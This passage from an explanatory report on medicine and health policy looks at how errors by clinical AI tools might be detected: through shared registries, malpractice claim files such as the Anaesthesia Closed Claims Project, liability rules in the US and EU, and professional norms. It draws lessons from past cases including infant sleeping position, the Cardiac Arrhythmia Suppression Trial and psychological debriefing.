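Hospitals that use the same model could look for failures together. Kellogg and colleagues say they could do this without sharing patient data if they all recorded AI use in the same format. The Royal College of Radiologists already keeps a registry of AI tools, which departments can use to find other hospitals with the same tool. The College asks departments to share their audit findings but cannot require them to, so its registry lacks the complete data that made the hip registries useful.

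A full AI registry would record the patient, tool, version and output at each use, and link them to later diagnoses. The maker usually has the technical details, while the hospital has the diagnoses. Whoever combines them should also be free to publish unfavourable results, which a company running its own registry would have an obvious reason to withhold. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* relied on the national joint registries of Australia, New Zealand, the UK, Sweden and Switzerland, which publicly name implants with unusually high revision rates.

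Someone also has to pay for registries and monitoring. Australia's government has supported the country's joint registry, the AOANJRR, since it began, and according to the registry, the federal health department still funds it. The Royal College of Radiologists calls funding essential for monitoring but does not say where it should come from. It also advises lighter checks for low-risk tools, so that monitoring does not use up the time that AI saves. If each hospital has to pay for its own monitoring, small hospitals will probably do the least, although they may differ most from the places where the maker tested the tool.

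Makers profit from the tools and are already legally responsible for monitoring them in the UK, so there is a good case for charging them, perhaps through a sales levy that funds an independent registry. The breast screening tool failed because of another company's update, and its maker could reasonably object to paying to find faults in a hospital's equipment. Makers could also reasonably object that a published false alarm could ruin sales of a safe product. A registry could reduce that risk by naming a product only after repeated alarms, since only three of the twelve hip sockets in the 2020 study had persistent ones. But if a tool changes every few months, the version that raised the first alarm may be replaced before there is a second.

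The maker of a general chatbot may have no hospital partner, but ChatGPT users who connect their medical records give OpenAI both their conversations and some of their outcomes. With users' consent, OpenAI could check whether people who received a certain kind of answer later fell ill, which no hospital or regulator can do at present. Outsiders would learn the result only if OpenAI chose to publish it. The people who connect their records may also differ from those who do not, whereas a hip registry is meant to include everyone who has the operation.

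## Malpractice claims as a record of errors

A court can order a company to hand over records of a product's failures that the company could otherwise keep private. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues a clinician for negligence must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. A clinician breaches the duty by falling short of the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Courts used to judge this mainly by what other doctors did, but they now give more weight to what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available.

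Suppose the hypothetical woman whose sodium fell after her doctor added an antifungal sues. Nobody disputes that the doctor owed her a duty of care, but her lawyers have to show that a competent doctor would have checked for the interaction and that low sodium, not age or a loose stair carpet, made her fall. They can demand her blood tests and the pharmacy's computer log, which may show that someone dismissed a software warning. A spontaneous report would probably not mention the log.

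Medical experts then reconstruct what happened. In the United States each side hires its own experts, and a jury chooses between accounts that may both be partisan. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The clinician's insurer keeps the file. Once the claim is closed (settled, dropped or decided), researchers can compare the file with others.

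### Anaesthesia and the Closed Claims Project

Anaesthetists made the best-known use of such files. In the early 1980s they paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine because their mistakes, though rare, could kill or brain-damage people who had come in for minor surgery. In 1982 *The Deep Sleep*, an ABC television programme, warned that 6,000 Americans a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia.

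Harvard's teaching hospitals had the same insurer, and anaesthesia accounted for a disproportionate share of its payouts. A committee led by the anaesthetist John Eichhorn reviewed the accidents, and in 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor the heart's rhythm, the patient's breathing and the circulation. Alarms had to detect a disconnected breathing circuit and a low oxygen supply. Anaesthetists could monitor the circulation with a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, but the standards did not require one.

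Eichhorn later counted serious anaesthetic accidents among healthier patients at these hospitals and found ten in about 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards and one in about 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by more than two-thirds, but a result at least this favourable would occur by chance alone about one time in five.

*Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* (Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national standard in 1986 and that European countries modelled their own on it. Better technology helped. Aoyagi discovered the principle of the oximeter in Japan in 1974, but American companies developed the fingertip version nearly ten years later, when concern about anaesthesia was growing in the United States. One contributor to the tribute estimates that an oximeter can give about a minute's warning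 of a cardiac arrest, a carbon dioxide monitor several minutes, and a heart trace ten seconds.

The society also started the Closed Claims Project in the mid-1980s. Insurers let practising anaesthetists read their files and record the sequence of events, the injury and any payment for each claim on a standard form. The anaesthetists also judged whether the care had been adequate and whether better monitoring would have prevented the injury.

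By 1990 the project had 1,541 claims from 17 insurers. Robert Caplan and colleagues found that breathing problems were the largest group, with 522 claims (34%), and that 85% of these patients had died or suffered brain damage. In 196 of the 522, the patient had received too little ventilation. In 94, someone had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, and in 87 the tube had been difficult to place.

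Anaesthetists commonly checked the tube's position by listening to the chest. In the oesophageal cases where the notes recorded this check, it had given false reassurance 48% of the time. The files together showed that the test was unreliable, whereas a single anaesthetist might make this mistake once in a career and blame bad luck. A carbon dioxide monitor was a better test.

An earlier analysis of about 900 claims had found another pattern. Fourteen healthy patients' hearts had stopped suddenly under spinal anaesthesia. Six of the patients died in hospital, and only one of the eight survivors recovered enough to live independently. Many anaesthetists had thought spinal anaesthesia very safe for healthy patients, and few would have seen even one such case.

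In 1989 John Tinker and colleagues used the project's files to study whether more monitoring could have prevented the injuries. Reviewers judged that it could have in 346 of the 1,097 claims with enough information, or about 32%. They thought that an oximeter and a carbon dioxide monitor together could have prevented 93% of those 346 injuries.

Like expert witnesses in court, the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have affected their judgement. Caplan and colleagues tested this in 1991 by giving 112 anaesthetists the same case histories with different outcomes. When the injury was described as permanent rather than temporary, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

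### Did the monitors save lives?

Trials have not shown that pulse oximeters reduce deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* (Burn, Chilton and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of randomised trials in which oximetry reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33–67% but had no statistically significant effect on mortality. In one trial, oximeters helped anaesthetists detect low oxygen in 7.9% of patients, compared with 0.4% without them.

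None of these trials was large enough to settle the question. Burn and colleagues use a figure of 467 anaesthesia-related deaths per million operations in low-income countries. If oximeters prevented 10% of them, as the paper assumes in its main calculation, a trial would need about 3.4 million patients in each group, using the same approximation as in the heart attack example. Even if oximeters prevented half, a trial would need about 140,000 in each group. The largest trial, in Denmark, had about 20,000 patients in total.

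Anaesthesia became much safer, but estimates of the improvement differ widely. Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, cite a review in which deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 anaesthetics to 1 in 200,000 after new safety measures, a drop of 95%. The review presented no data on statistical significance. Burn and colleagues put the fall at 64% in high-income countries since the 1980s. Neither figure isolates the oximeter's effect, because hospitals also adopted other monitors, safer drugs and better training over the same years.

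The Closed Claims Project's own data raise a similar doubt. Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported in 2006 that the proportion of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000. Anaesthetists had used both an oximeter and a carbon dioxide monitor in 6% of claims in 1985 and 70% in 1989, but the trend did not visibly change.

Pulse oximeters detect so many more episodes of low oxygen that they probably save some lives, and the failure to show an effect on deaths is no reason to stop using them. But the evidence that malpractice claims made anaesthesia safer is weaker than many accounts suggest. The claims showed how patients came to harm, but could not show how much the remedy helped.

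Such files also come from sources other than lawsuits. Japan's anaesthetists set up a national survey of anaesthesia accidents and kept it going when some staff wanted to abandon it because they found it too much work. According to Miyasaka and colleagues, the survey led to guidance on massive bleeding and on blood clots in the lungs.

### Injuries that bring no claim

Most injured patients never sue. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims, and estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Others may complain to a professional regulator instead, and many never learn that anyone made a mistake.

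At that rate, claims would be almost useless for detecting a short-lived fault. The tool in the earlier example injured ten people a month and was gone after four months. Even if all 40 injuries were due to negligence, they would produce 0.6 claims on average, with a 55% chance of no claims and about a 2% chance of three or more.

Malpractice claims are not a fair sample of errors. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the payout, so they have little reason to take a case about a minor harm such as a week of nausea. Settlements are often confidential, which may keep the details from other patients and hospitals even when the insurer has a thorough file. Claims also don't show how many patients were treated. If breathing problems fall from 34% of claims to 20%, anaesthetists may have become better at managing breathing, or patients may have started to sue more often about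 something else.

### A claim's timeline and a model's

In 2006 David Studdert and colleagues reported on 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. On average, five years passed between the injury and the claim's closure, and a third of claims took six years or more. The table compares the timeline of a claim of average length with that of an AI model released on the day of the injury. The steps before closure are only illustrative.

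| Time after injury | The claim | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The patient asks for medical records | A chatbot's maker may have changed the default |
| 16 months | Lawyers look for expert witnesses | Half of comparable versions have left the OpenRouter marketplace |
| 2–3 years | The deadline for suing passes in many US states | Several newer versions are in use |
| 5 years | The parties settle | A default that changes every three months has changed 20 times |
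| 6 years or more | Researchers read the file | Few people may remember the version |

Hospitals may be able to shorten part of this delay. The University of Michigan's health system began to disclose harmful errors to patients and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Cardoso and colleagues report that the median time from a claim to its resolution then fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years, and the monthly rate of lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Earlier malpractice reforms in the state may explain some of the change. Eleven months is still a long time in the life of an AI model, and it doesn't include the time before someone makes a claim.

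A claim that takes years to resolve can still be useful if later versions of the tool make the same error. Anaesthetists went on mistakenly putting tubes into the oesophagus for years, so lessons from 1970s claim files could help protect patients in the 1990s. If language models keep losing track of a medicine mentioned early in a long conversation, an old claim about warfarin could be just as useful. But someone would have to test the current version to find out whether it still does this.

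### AI in the courts

Few malpractice claims involving clinical AI have produced public findings. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims involving AI. Experts cited by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* say there are few legal precedents for how AI affects malpractice in a field like radiology.

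A case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court concerned a death after the use of software that screened for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A court that decides a case on a contract term does not need to establish whether the software failed, or for which patients it would fail again. The ruling would not help a cardiologist decide when to distrust the tool.

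Lawsuits over general chatbots differ from malpractice claims because there may be no clinician to accuse. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint named GPT-4o and quoted from his conversations with it, which they had found on his phone. It gives only one side's account, but it made these details public within five months of his death, while a closed claim might have taken five years.

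### Mock juries

Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In one case, written by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient was left with irreversible brain damage. Bettelheim reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when an AI tool had flagged the bleed. In another case, a patient died after the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. When the AI had also missed the problem, 50.0% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 63.5% in the cancer case, according to the researchers' paper in *NEJM AI*.

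The radiologist's reading was equally wrong each time, so the AI's answer alone caused the difference. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because a warning from a tool that raises many false alarms is weaker evidence that a careful doctor would have seen something.

Tacconelli and colleagues asked participants in the United States and Germany a slightly different question. The participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that another reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

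| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. They judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally when the AI recommended a non-standard dose. The German doctors' views matter because doctors serve as court experts in Germany, and they were more lenient overall than either public sample.

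Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The results support this, though the largest gap was less than three-quarters of a point and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. Under rules set in advance, the researchers excluded more than 40% of the original participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. They collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

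Neither experiment reproduces a trial, in which jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate before reaching a verdict. Both studies still indicate that a doctor is legally safer siding with the AI, at least when it recommends standard care or flags an abnormality.

### How rewarding agreement could hide errors

This incentive could distort the record of AI errors. Suppose 100 patients sue because a radiologist dismissed a correct AI warning about a brain bleed, and another 100 sue because the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. At the rates in Bernstein's experiment, about 73 patients in the first group and 50 in the second would win. Lawyers who are paid only if they win would probably come to prefer cases in which the AI was right. A future closed claims project would then include many cases of doctors dismissing correct AI warnings and relatively few of AI missing something,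 so AI would look more reliable than it was.

Fear of lawsuits could also hide a tool's false alarms. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 50 scans in 1,000, and radiologists dismiss 40 of those flags. A hospital that tracks disagreements would record all 40 and have reason to check the tool. If fear of a lawsuit makes radiologists dismiss only 10 and order follow-up scans for the rest, recorded disagreements fall by three-quarters even though the tool is no better. The follow-up scans would be normal, but they would reveal the problem only if someone compared them with the original flags. Another 30 patients would also have had an unnecessary scan and perhaps two anxious weeks. Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine".

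Doctors can be swayed by AI even without a legal incentive. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews small or limited experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. But agreeing with AI can also be good for patients. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 might have done better by deferring to it more often.

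A legal incentive to agree with the AI could therefore improve care on average and still make the remaining errors harder to find. Telling jurors the tool's error rate would weaken that incentive, if anyone has measured the rate for the version and kind of patient in question. Hospitals could also have radiologists record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would keep a record of any disagreement even if the radiologist then changed their mind, though a patient's lawyer could use the first opinion in court. Bernstein's group has found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, but Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time to do it.

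### Who should be liable?

In most US states, the health care provider is currently liable for mistakes made by medical AI, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI. In Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026), Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for their mistakes. Hospitals' concerns include agents that act outside protected systems and expose patients' records.

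The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to move responsibility away from doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate duties. The AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These clauses require one party to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a developer's mistake.

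In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It argues that manufacturers and vendors should be responsible, and that hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product should answer for its errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. In an AMA example reported by Bettelheim, an AI product makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check it.

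That example is persuasive, but shielding doctors from all liability would weaken their incentive to catch the AI's errors. A doctor is sometimes the only person who could notice that the AI's advice makes no sense for a particular patient. The AMA's general principle, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm, would leave doctors responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught.

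British doctors have a similar concern. The Medical Protection Society helps doctors pay for claims, so it would gain if developers paid more of them. In 2025 its research foundation and the University of York published a white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, which warned that clinicians might stop using AI tools if they were blamed for the tools' errors. The paper said that AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations until product liability law had changed.

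Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, arguing that hospitals cannot see inside the systems. AdvaMed, the US trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can also use their licences to leave responsibility with doctors, as in Alabama. However, Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson says the state is considering shared liability.

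How much people can learn about an AI tool's failure from a claim depends partly on who is sued. A claim against a doctor may produce the medical notes and the doctor's recollection, while one against the developer can also produce the tool's version history, internal tests and complaints from other hospitals. Developers are also more likely to correct a fault if they pay for the injuries it causes. But they could settle quickly and confidentially, so making them pay will not by itself make the evidence public.

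### New product liability rules in the European Union

The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Claims against doctors stay under each country's own law.

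Under the directive, a maker can be liable for a defect that arises after sale if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary security update, that was within the maker's control. A substantially modified product can count as a new one. These rules should make it harder for a company to avoid liability for later defects by arguing that its tool was safe when first sold.

The rules on evidence may matter more for learning. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

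It is less certain how the directive will apply to a chatbot's advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker might argue that a suggestion to take ibuprofen is also just information. The better argument seems to be that a chatbot generates its answer for one user, so a harmful answer is a failure of the software. The new rules are too recent for any court to have decided this.

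### How claims could teach sooner

Insurers know about a claim long before it closes, so they could share a short description as soon as the claim arrives, giving the tool, version, date and injury but no names and no finding of fault. If a patient sues 18 months after an injury and the claim closes five years after the injury, this would make the information available three and a half years earlier. Investigators would have to treat the description as an allegation, much like a spontaneous report. Defendants would worry that plaintiffs might use it against them. US law already protects safety information that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, and legislators could extend similar protection to insurers.

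Pooling claims from different insurers would help because AI claims are likely to be rare and scattered among them. The Closed Claims Project shows that competing insurers will open their files to a professional body they trust. A similar project for AI would need a standard question in every file about whether an AI tool influenced the care. Doctors may not know the answer, since a tool can draft a note or reorder a waiting list without their noticing. Even a complete pool of claims would miss most injuries, because only a small fraction lead to claims.

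The most useful reform may be a duty to preserve logs. US courts generally expect companies to keep relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but by then the company may already have deleted the conversation. A patient whose cancer the AI missed may not find out for two years. The EU's disclosure rule does not solve this, because it covers only evidence the company still has, so a company that deletes its logs early has less to disclose.

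For authorised devices, regulators could require makers and hospitals to keep each input and output, along with the software version, for at least as long as a patient can sue. This should be manageable, since hospitals already keep scans and notes for years. Applying the same rule to chatbots would be more intrusive, because it would mean storing hundreds of millions of people's private health conversations, including ones they had tried to delete. A report button that saves the conversation and the version would be less intrusive, but the man on warfarin would press it only if he already suspected the chatbot.

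## Professional norms and how harmful practices survive

A warning from a malpractice file or a registry protects patients only if clinicians who never saw the original cases act on it. Such warnings reach clinicians in several ways. A drug's label lists its contraindications, and pharmacy software turns some of them into alerts. Professional bodies review the research and write treatment guidelines. Supervisors teach trainees many unwritten lessons by stopping them before they make a familiar mistake. Departments hold case review meetings to discuss patients who died or were harmed and what staff could have done differently. Some of the lessons are added to checklists, which staff read aloud before an operation or another risky step.

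Clinicians who ignore what their colleagues know can also lose their licence. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers the UK's doctors, and a tribunal service hears its most serious cases. According to the GMC, there were 160 tribunals in 2025. They found the doctor's fitness to practise impaired in 124 cases and struck 48 doctors off the register.

In the invented case of the woman whose antifungal interacted with her blood-pressure tablet, her doctor could have learned of the interaction from a software alert or from a supervisor's remark ten years earlier. The remark may work better because the doctor doesn't have to look anything up, but it is also harder to correct if it is wrong.

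### Infant sleeping position

For decades, until the early 1990s, health professionals commonly told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which made cot death more likely. They did so partly because they feared that a baby lying on its back would choke on vomit.

Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) traces the evidence against advising parents to put babies to sleep on their front back to 1944, when a study noted that 68% of infants who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) were lying on their front. That figure means little without knowing how many healthy babies slept the same way, a comparison researchers had made by 1970. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) pooled the studies available by 1970 and put the odds of SIDS at 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. The lower end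 of the 95% interval was only 1.15, so a sceptic in 1970 could reasonably have asked for more data. But pooling studies was not yet common in medicine, and probably nobody had seen the combined figure. More studies followed from Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere before the advice changed about 20 years later.

Parents then changed their habits quickly. In US surveys by Marian Willinger and colleagues, the share of babies who slept on their front fell from 70% in 1992 to 24% in 1996. The new advice came about 20 years after there was usable evidence for it, and most families followed it within about four more years.

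The US rate of SIDS fell from 1.3 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 0.6 in 2002. With roughly four million births a year, that is about 2,800 fewer deaths each year. However, the campaigns also gave other advice on safe sleeping, and some of the fall may have had other causes.

Doctors were unlikely to discover from experience that sleeping on the front raised a baby's risk of SIDS. At the 1990 rate, a doctor who looked after 100 new babies a year would see a case of SIDS about once every eight years, and nearly all the babies who slept on their fronts were fine.

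### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. The treatment seemed plausible because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, many of them suddenly from a disturbed heart rhythm, and the drugs encainide and flecainide were good at stopping the extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from before flecainide's approval in 1985 had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. But advertisements in medical journals played this risk down.

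The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which a US government institute sponsored, tested whether stopping extra heartbeats saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died. At these rates, the drugs would cause about 480 extra deaths per 10,000 such patients in ten months.

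A doctor with 20 of these patients would have had little chance of noticing the harm. At the trial's death rates, the chance of two or more of them dying within ten months was about 15% without the drugs and 51% with them, and two deaths among 20 people with damaged hearts would not have seemed strange. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances gave no warning either, because they were about equally common in both groups. Patients' heart traces also showed fewer extra beats, so the treatment appeared to be working.

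CAST established the harm with fewer than 1,500 patients. Four years of ordinary use, by far more people, had not.

Within about two weeks of the board's review, the FDA and the manufacturers had restricted the drugs to life-threatening rhythm disturbances, and doctors had to change their prescribing quickly. Patients read about it in the newspapers at the same time as their doctors, and many of the doctors were furious. The Ohio State Medical Association drew up an emergency resolution asking agencies to educate physicians before releasing such news to the public. According to Maloney, the agencies believed that informing doctors separately would have taken several months and might have cost lives, and given the death rates in the trial, they were surely right.

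### How often trials overturn established practice

To find out how common results like CAST's are, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, reviewed every original article in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. They set aside the 1,373 trials of new practices and searched the rest for what they call medical reversals, in which an established practice turns out to be no better than an older or lesser one. They identified 415 candidates and dropped 19 because a systematic review contradicted them, which left 396.

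The paper reports that reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but that total includes trials of new treatments, which cannot reverse an established one. Among the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, the share is 24%. The share is lower for cancer treatment. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers ten years of leading cancer journals, lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

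Researchers often run a trial because they already doubt a practice, and leading journals may prefer surprising results, so it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of medicine does not work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or they could document its use outside research, even if few doctors had adopted it. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

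Many of these practices were useless, but some did harm. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were almost as common with thigh-length stockings (10%) as without them (10.5%). Adverse events occurred in 5% of the patients who wore the stockings and 1% of those who did not. Since the 1970s, doctors had also threaded a catheter into the artery to the lungs to guide the treatment of heart failure. When researchers finally compared this with ordinary clinical assessment, the catheter nearly doubled the rate of adverse events, from 11.5% to 21.9%, and did not help patients live longer.

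### Harms of talking therapies

Researchers can overturn a practice only if they measure the right outcome, and trials of talking therapies have often not measured harm. In *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014) examined 82 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health Research. None of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report. Readers cannot tell from these reports whether nobody came to harm or whether the researchers failed to notice, record or publish the harm.

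Some teams had ruled out harm in advance. One wrote in its protocol that there was "no evidence that CBT [cognitive behavioural therapy] is harmful". Other teams borrowed their definitions of adverse events from drug research. Of the psychological protocols that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, but only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

Duggan and colleagues began their review because of a UK trial that had looked for harm. The trial, which tested a problem-solving programme for people with personality disorder, stopped recruiting in 2012 after overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts were more common among those receiving the treatment. Its steering committee could not rule out that the programme was responsible.

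Other reviews show a similar gap. In 2014 Jonsson and colleagues found that only 28 of 132 trials of psychological treatments (21%) had monitored harms, and only four had reported them fully, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research. Recording seems to have improved since. *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* found explicit reports of harmful events in 60% of 85 trials, though it started from trials with published protocols, whose researchers may be more careful than most. Trials of mental health apps report harms less often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 app trials reported adverse events. Where there were data, about 7% of app users got worse, no more than in the comparison groups.

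### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, many services offered people a single session of psychological debriefing within hours or days of a disaster or accident, to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The survivor went over the event and the feelings it had caused, and the counsellor explained common reactions. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) called debriefing standard clinical practice despite uncertain evidence that it worked.

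Most people recover from a trauma without help. Counsellors therefore saw most of the people they debriefed get better, which gave them good reason to believe in debriefing. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a later analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, left out studies without a proper control group because they could not separate the effect of the session from natural recovery.

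Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 randomised trials and found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevented PTSD or reduced distress. They concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease."

The evidence that debriefing makes people worse is weaker. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, found PTSD 13 months later in 26% of debriefed patients and 9% of those not debriefed. However, the debriefed group had worse burns and more symptoms at the start.

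*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou and colleagues, 2003) followed people who had been hospitalised with injuries. Among those most distressed at the start, patients who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while those who were not debriefed recovered. This result is alarming, but the researchers could reach only 61 of the original 106 patients, and only about 17 of those had been highly distressed. The debriefed patients in this small group also had more severe injuries, although adjusting for injury severity did not fully remove the difference.

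According to *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, the debriefing trials with the longest follow-up were the most likely to find harm, so a counsellor who saw each survivor once would not have learned of it. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* describes how most guidelines came to advise against routine debriefing after a first negative review in 1997, though many people still expect it. Some disagreement remains about group sessions for emergency workers, which are longer and more structured than the sessions in Mayou and colleagues' trial.

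Patients' gratitude is no better a guide. Duggan and colleagues describe a trial that gave boys at risk of delinquency five years of supportive counselling, which they and their parents appreciated. When researchers traced the boys 30 years after the trial ended, they found no difference within most of the matched pairs. Where the two boys in a pair did differ, the counselled boy had fared worse on measures that included early death, alcoholism and reoffending, and those who had received the most help fared worst.

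### Harms that look like the illness

Clinicians who use a treatment for years are likely to notice harms that are rare and distinctive, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused. They can miss harms that resemble the illness, because they already have an explanation for them. They naturally attributed a death on flecainide to the patient's heart disease, and nightmares that persisted after a debriefing to the crash the patient had survived. Another ten years of the same experience might not have changed their minds, because they had no similar group of untreated patients for comparison.

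Medicine's understanding of its older treatments is therefore incomplete. A drug's label may describe rashes and liver failure thoroughly and still omit a harm that kills far more people.

Most serious injuries from clinical AI tools probably resemble the illness too, though the bromide poisoning was an exception. If software misses a cancer, doctors later find a larger tumor, as they would if the tumor had grown fast.

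AI tools have one advantage over flecainide because they produce an output that someone can check without waiting to see what happens to the patient. If an AI-drafted discharge summary lists a drug the patient has never taken, it is wrong whether or not anyone is harmed, and the error can be identifiable even when any injury it causes looks like one with another cause.

This works only if there is a right answer to compare with. Whether a lonely or frightened person should talk to a chatbot every evening is more like the question of whether debriefing helps. Every reply might be kind and accurate, and the user might be grateful, but the habit could still slow their recovery. Reading the transcripts would not show whether it did, but a long comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot might.

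### First complaints about clinicians' use of AI

Professional regulators have begun to deal with AI but have had very few cases so far. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the British health service. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage, the first stage, and investigated the other two. One of those investigations had closed by July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026.

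The GMC received 13,645 concerns about doctors in 2025 (Dean, 2026, *Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year*). Eight of these, about one in 1,700, involved AI, and the GMC investigated two of them. The RCGP (2026), the professional body for general practitioners (GPs), says that 90% of all complaints close at triage, but eight cases are too few to show that the GMC treats AI complaints differently.

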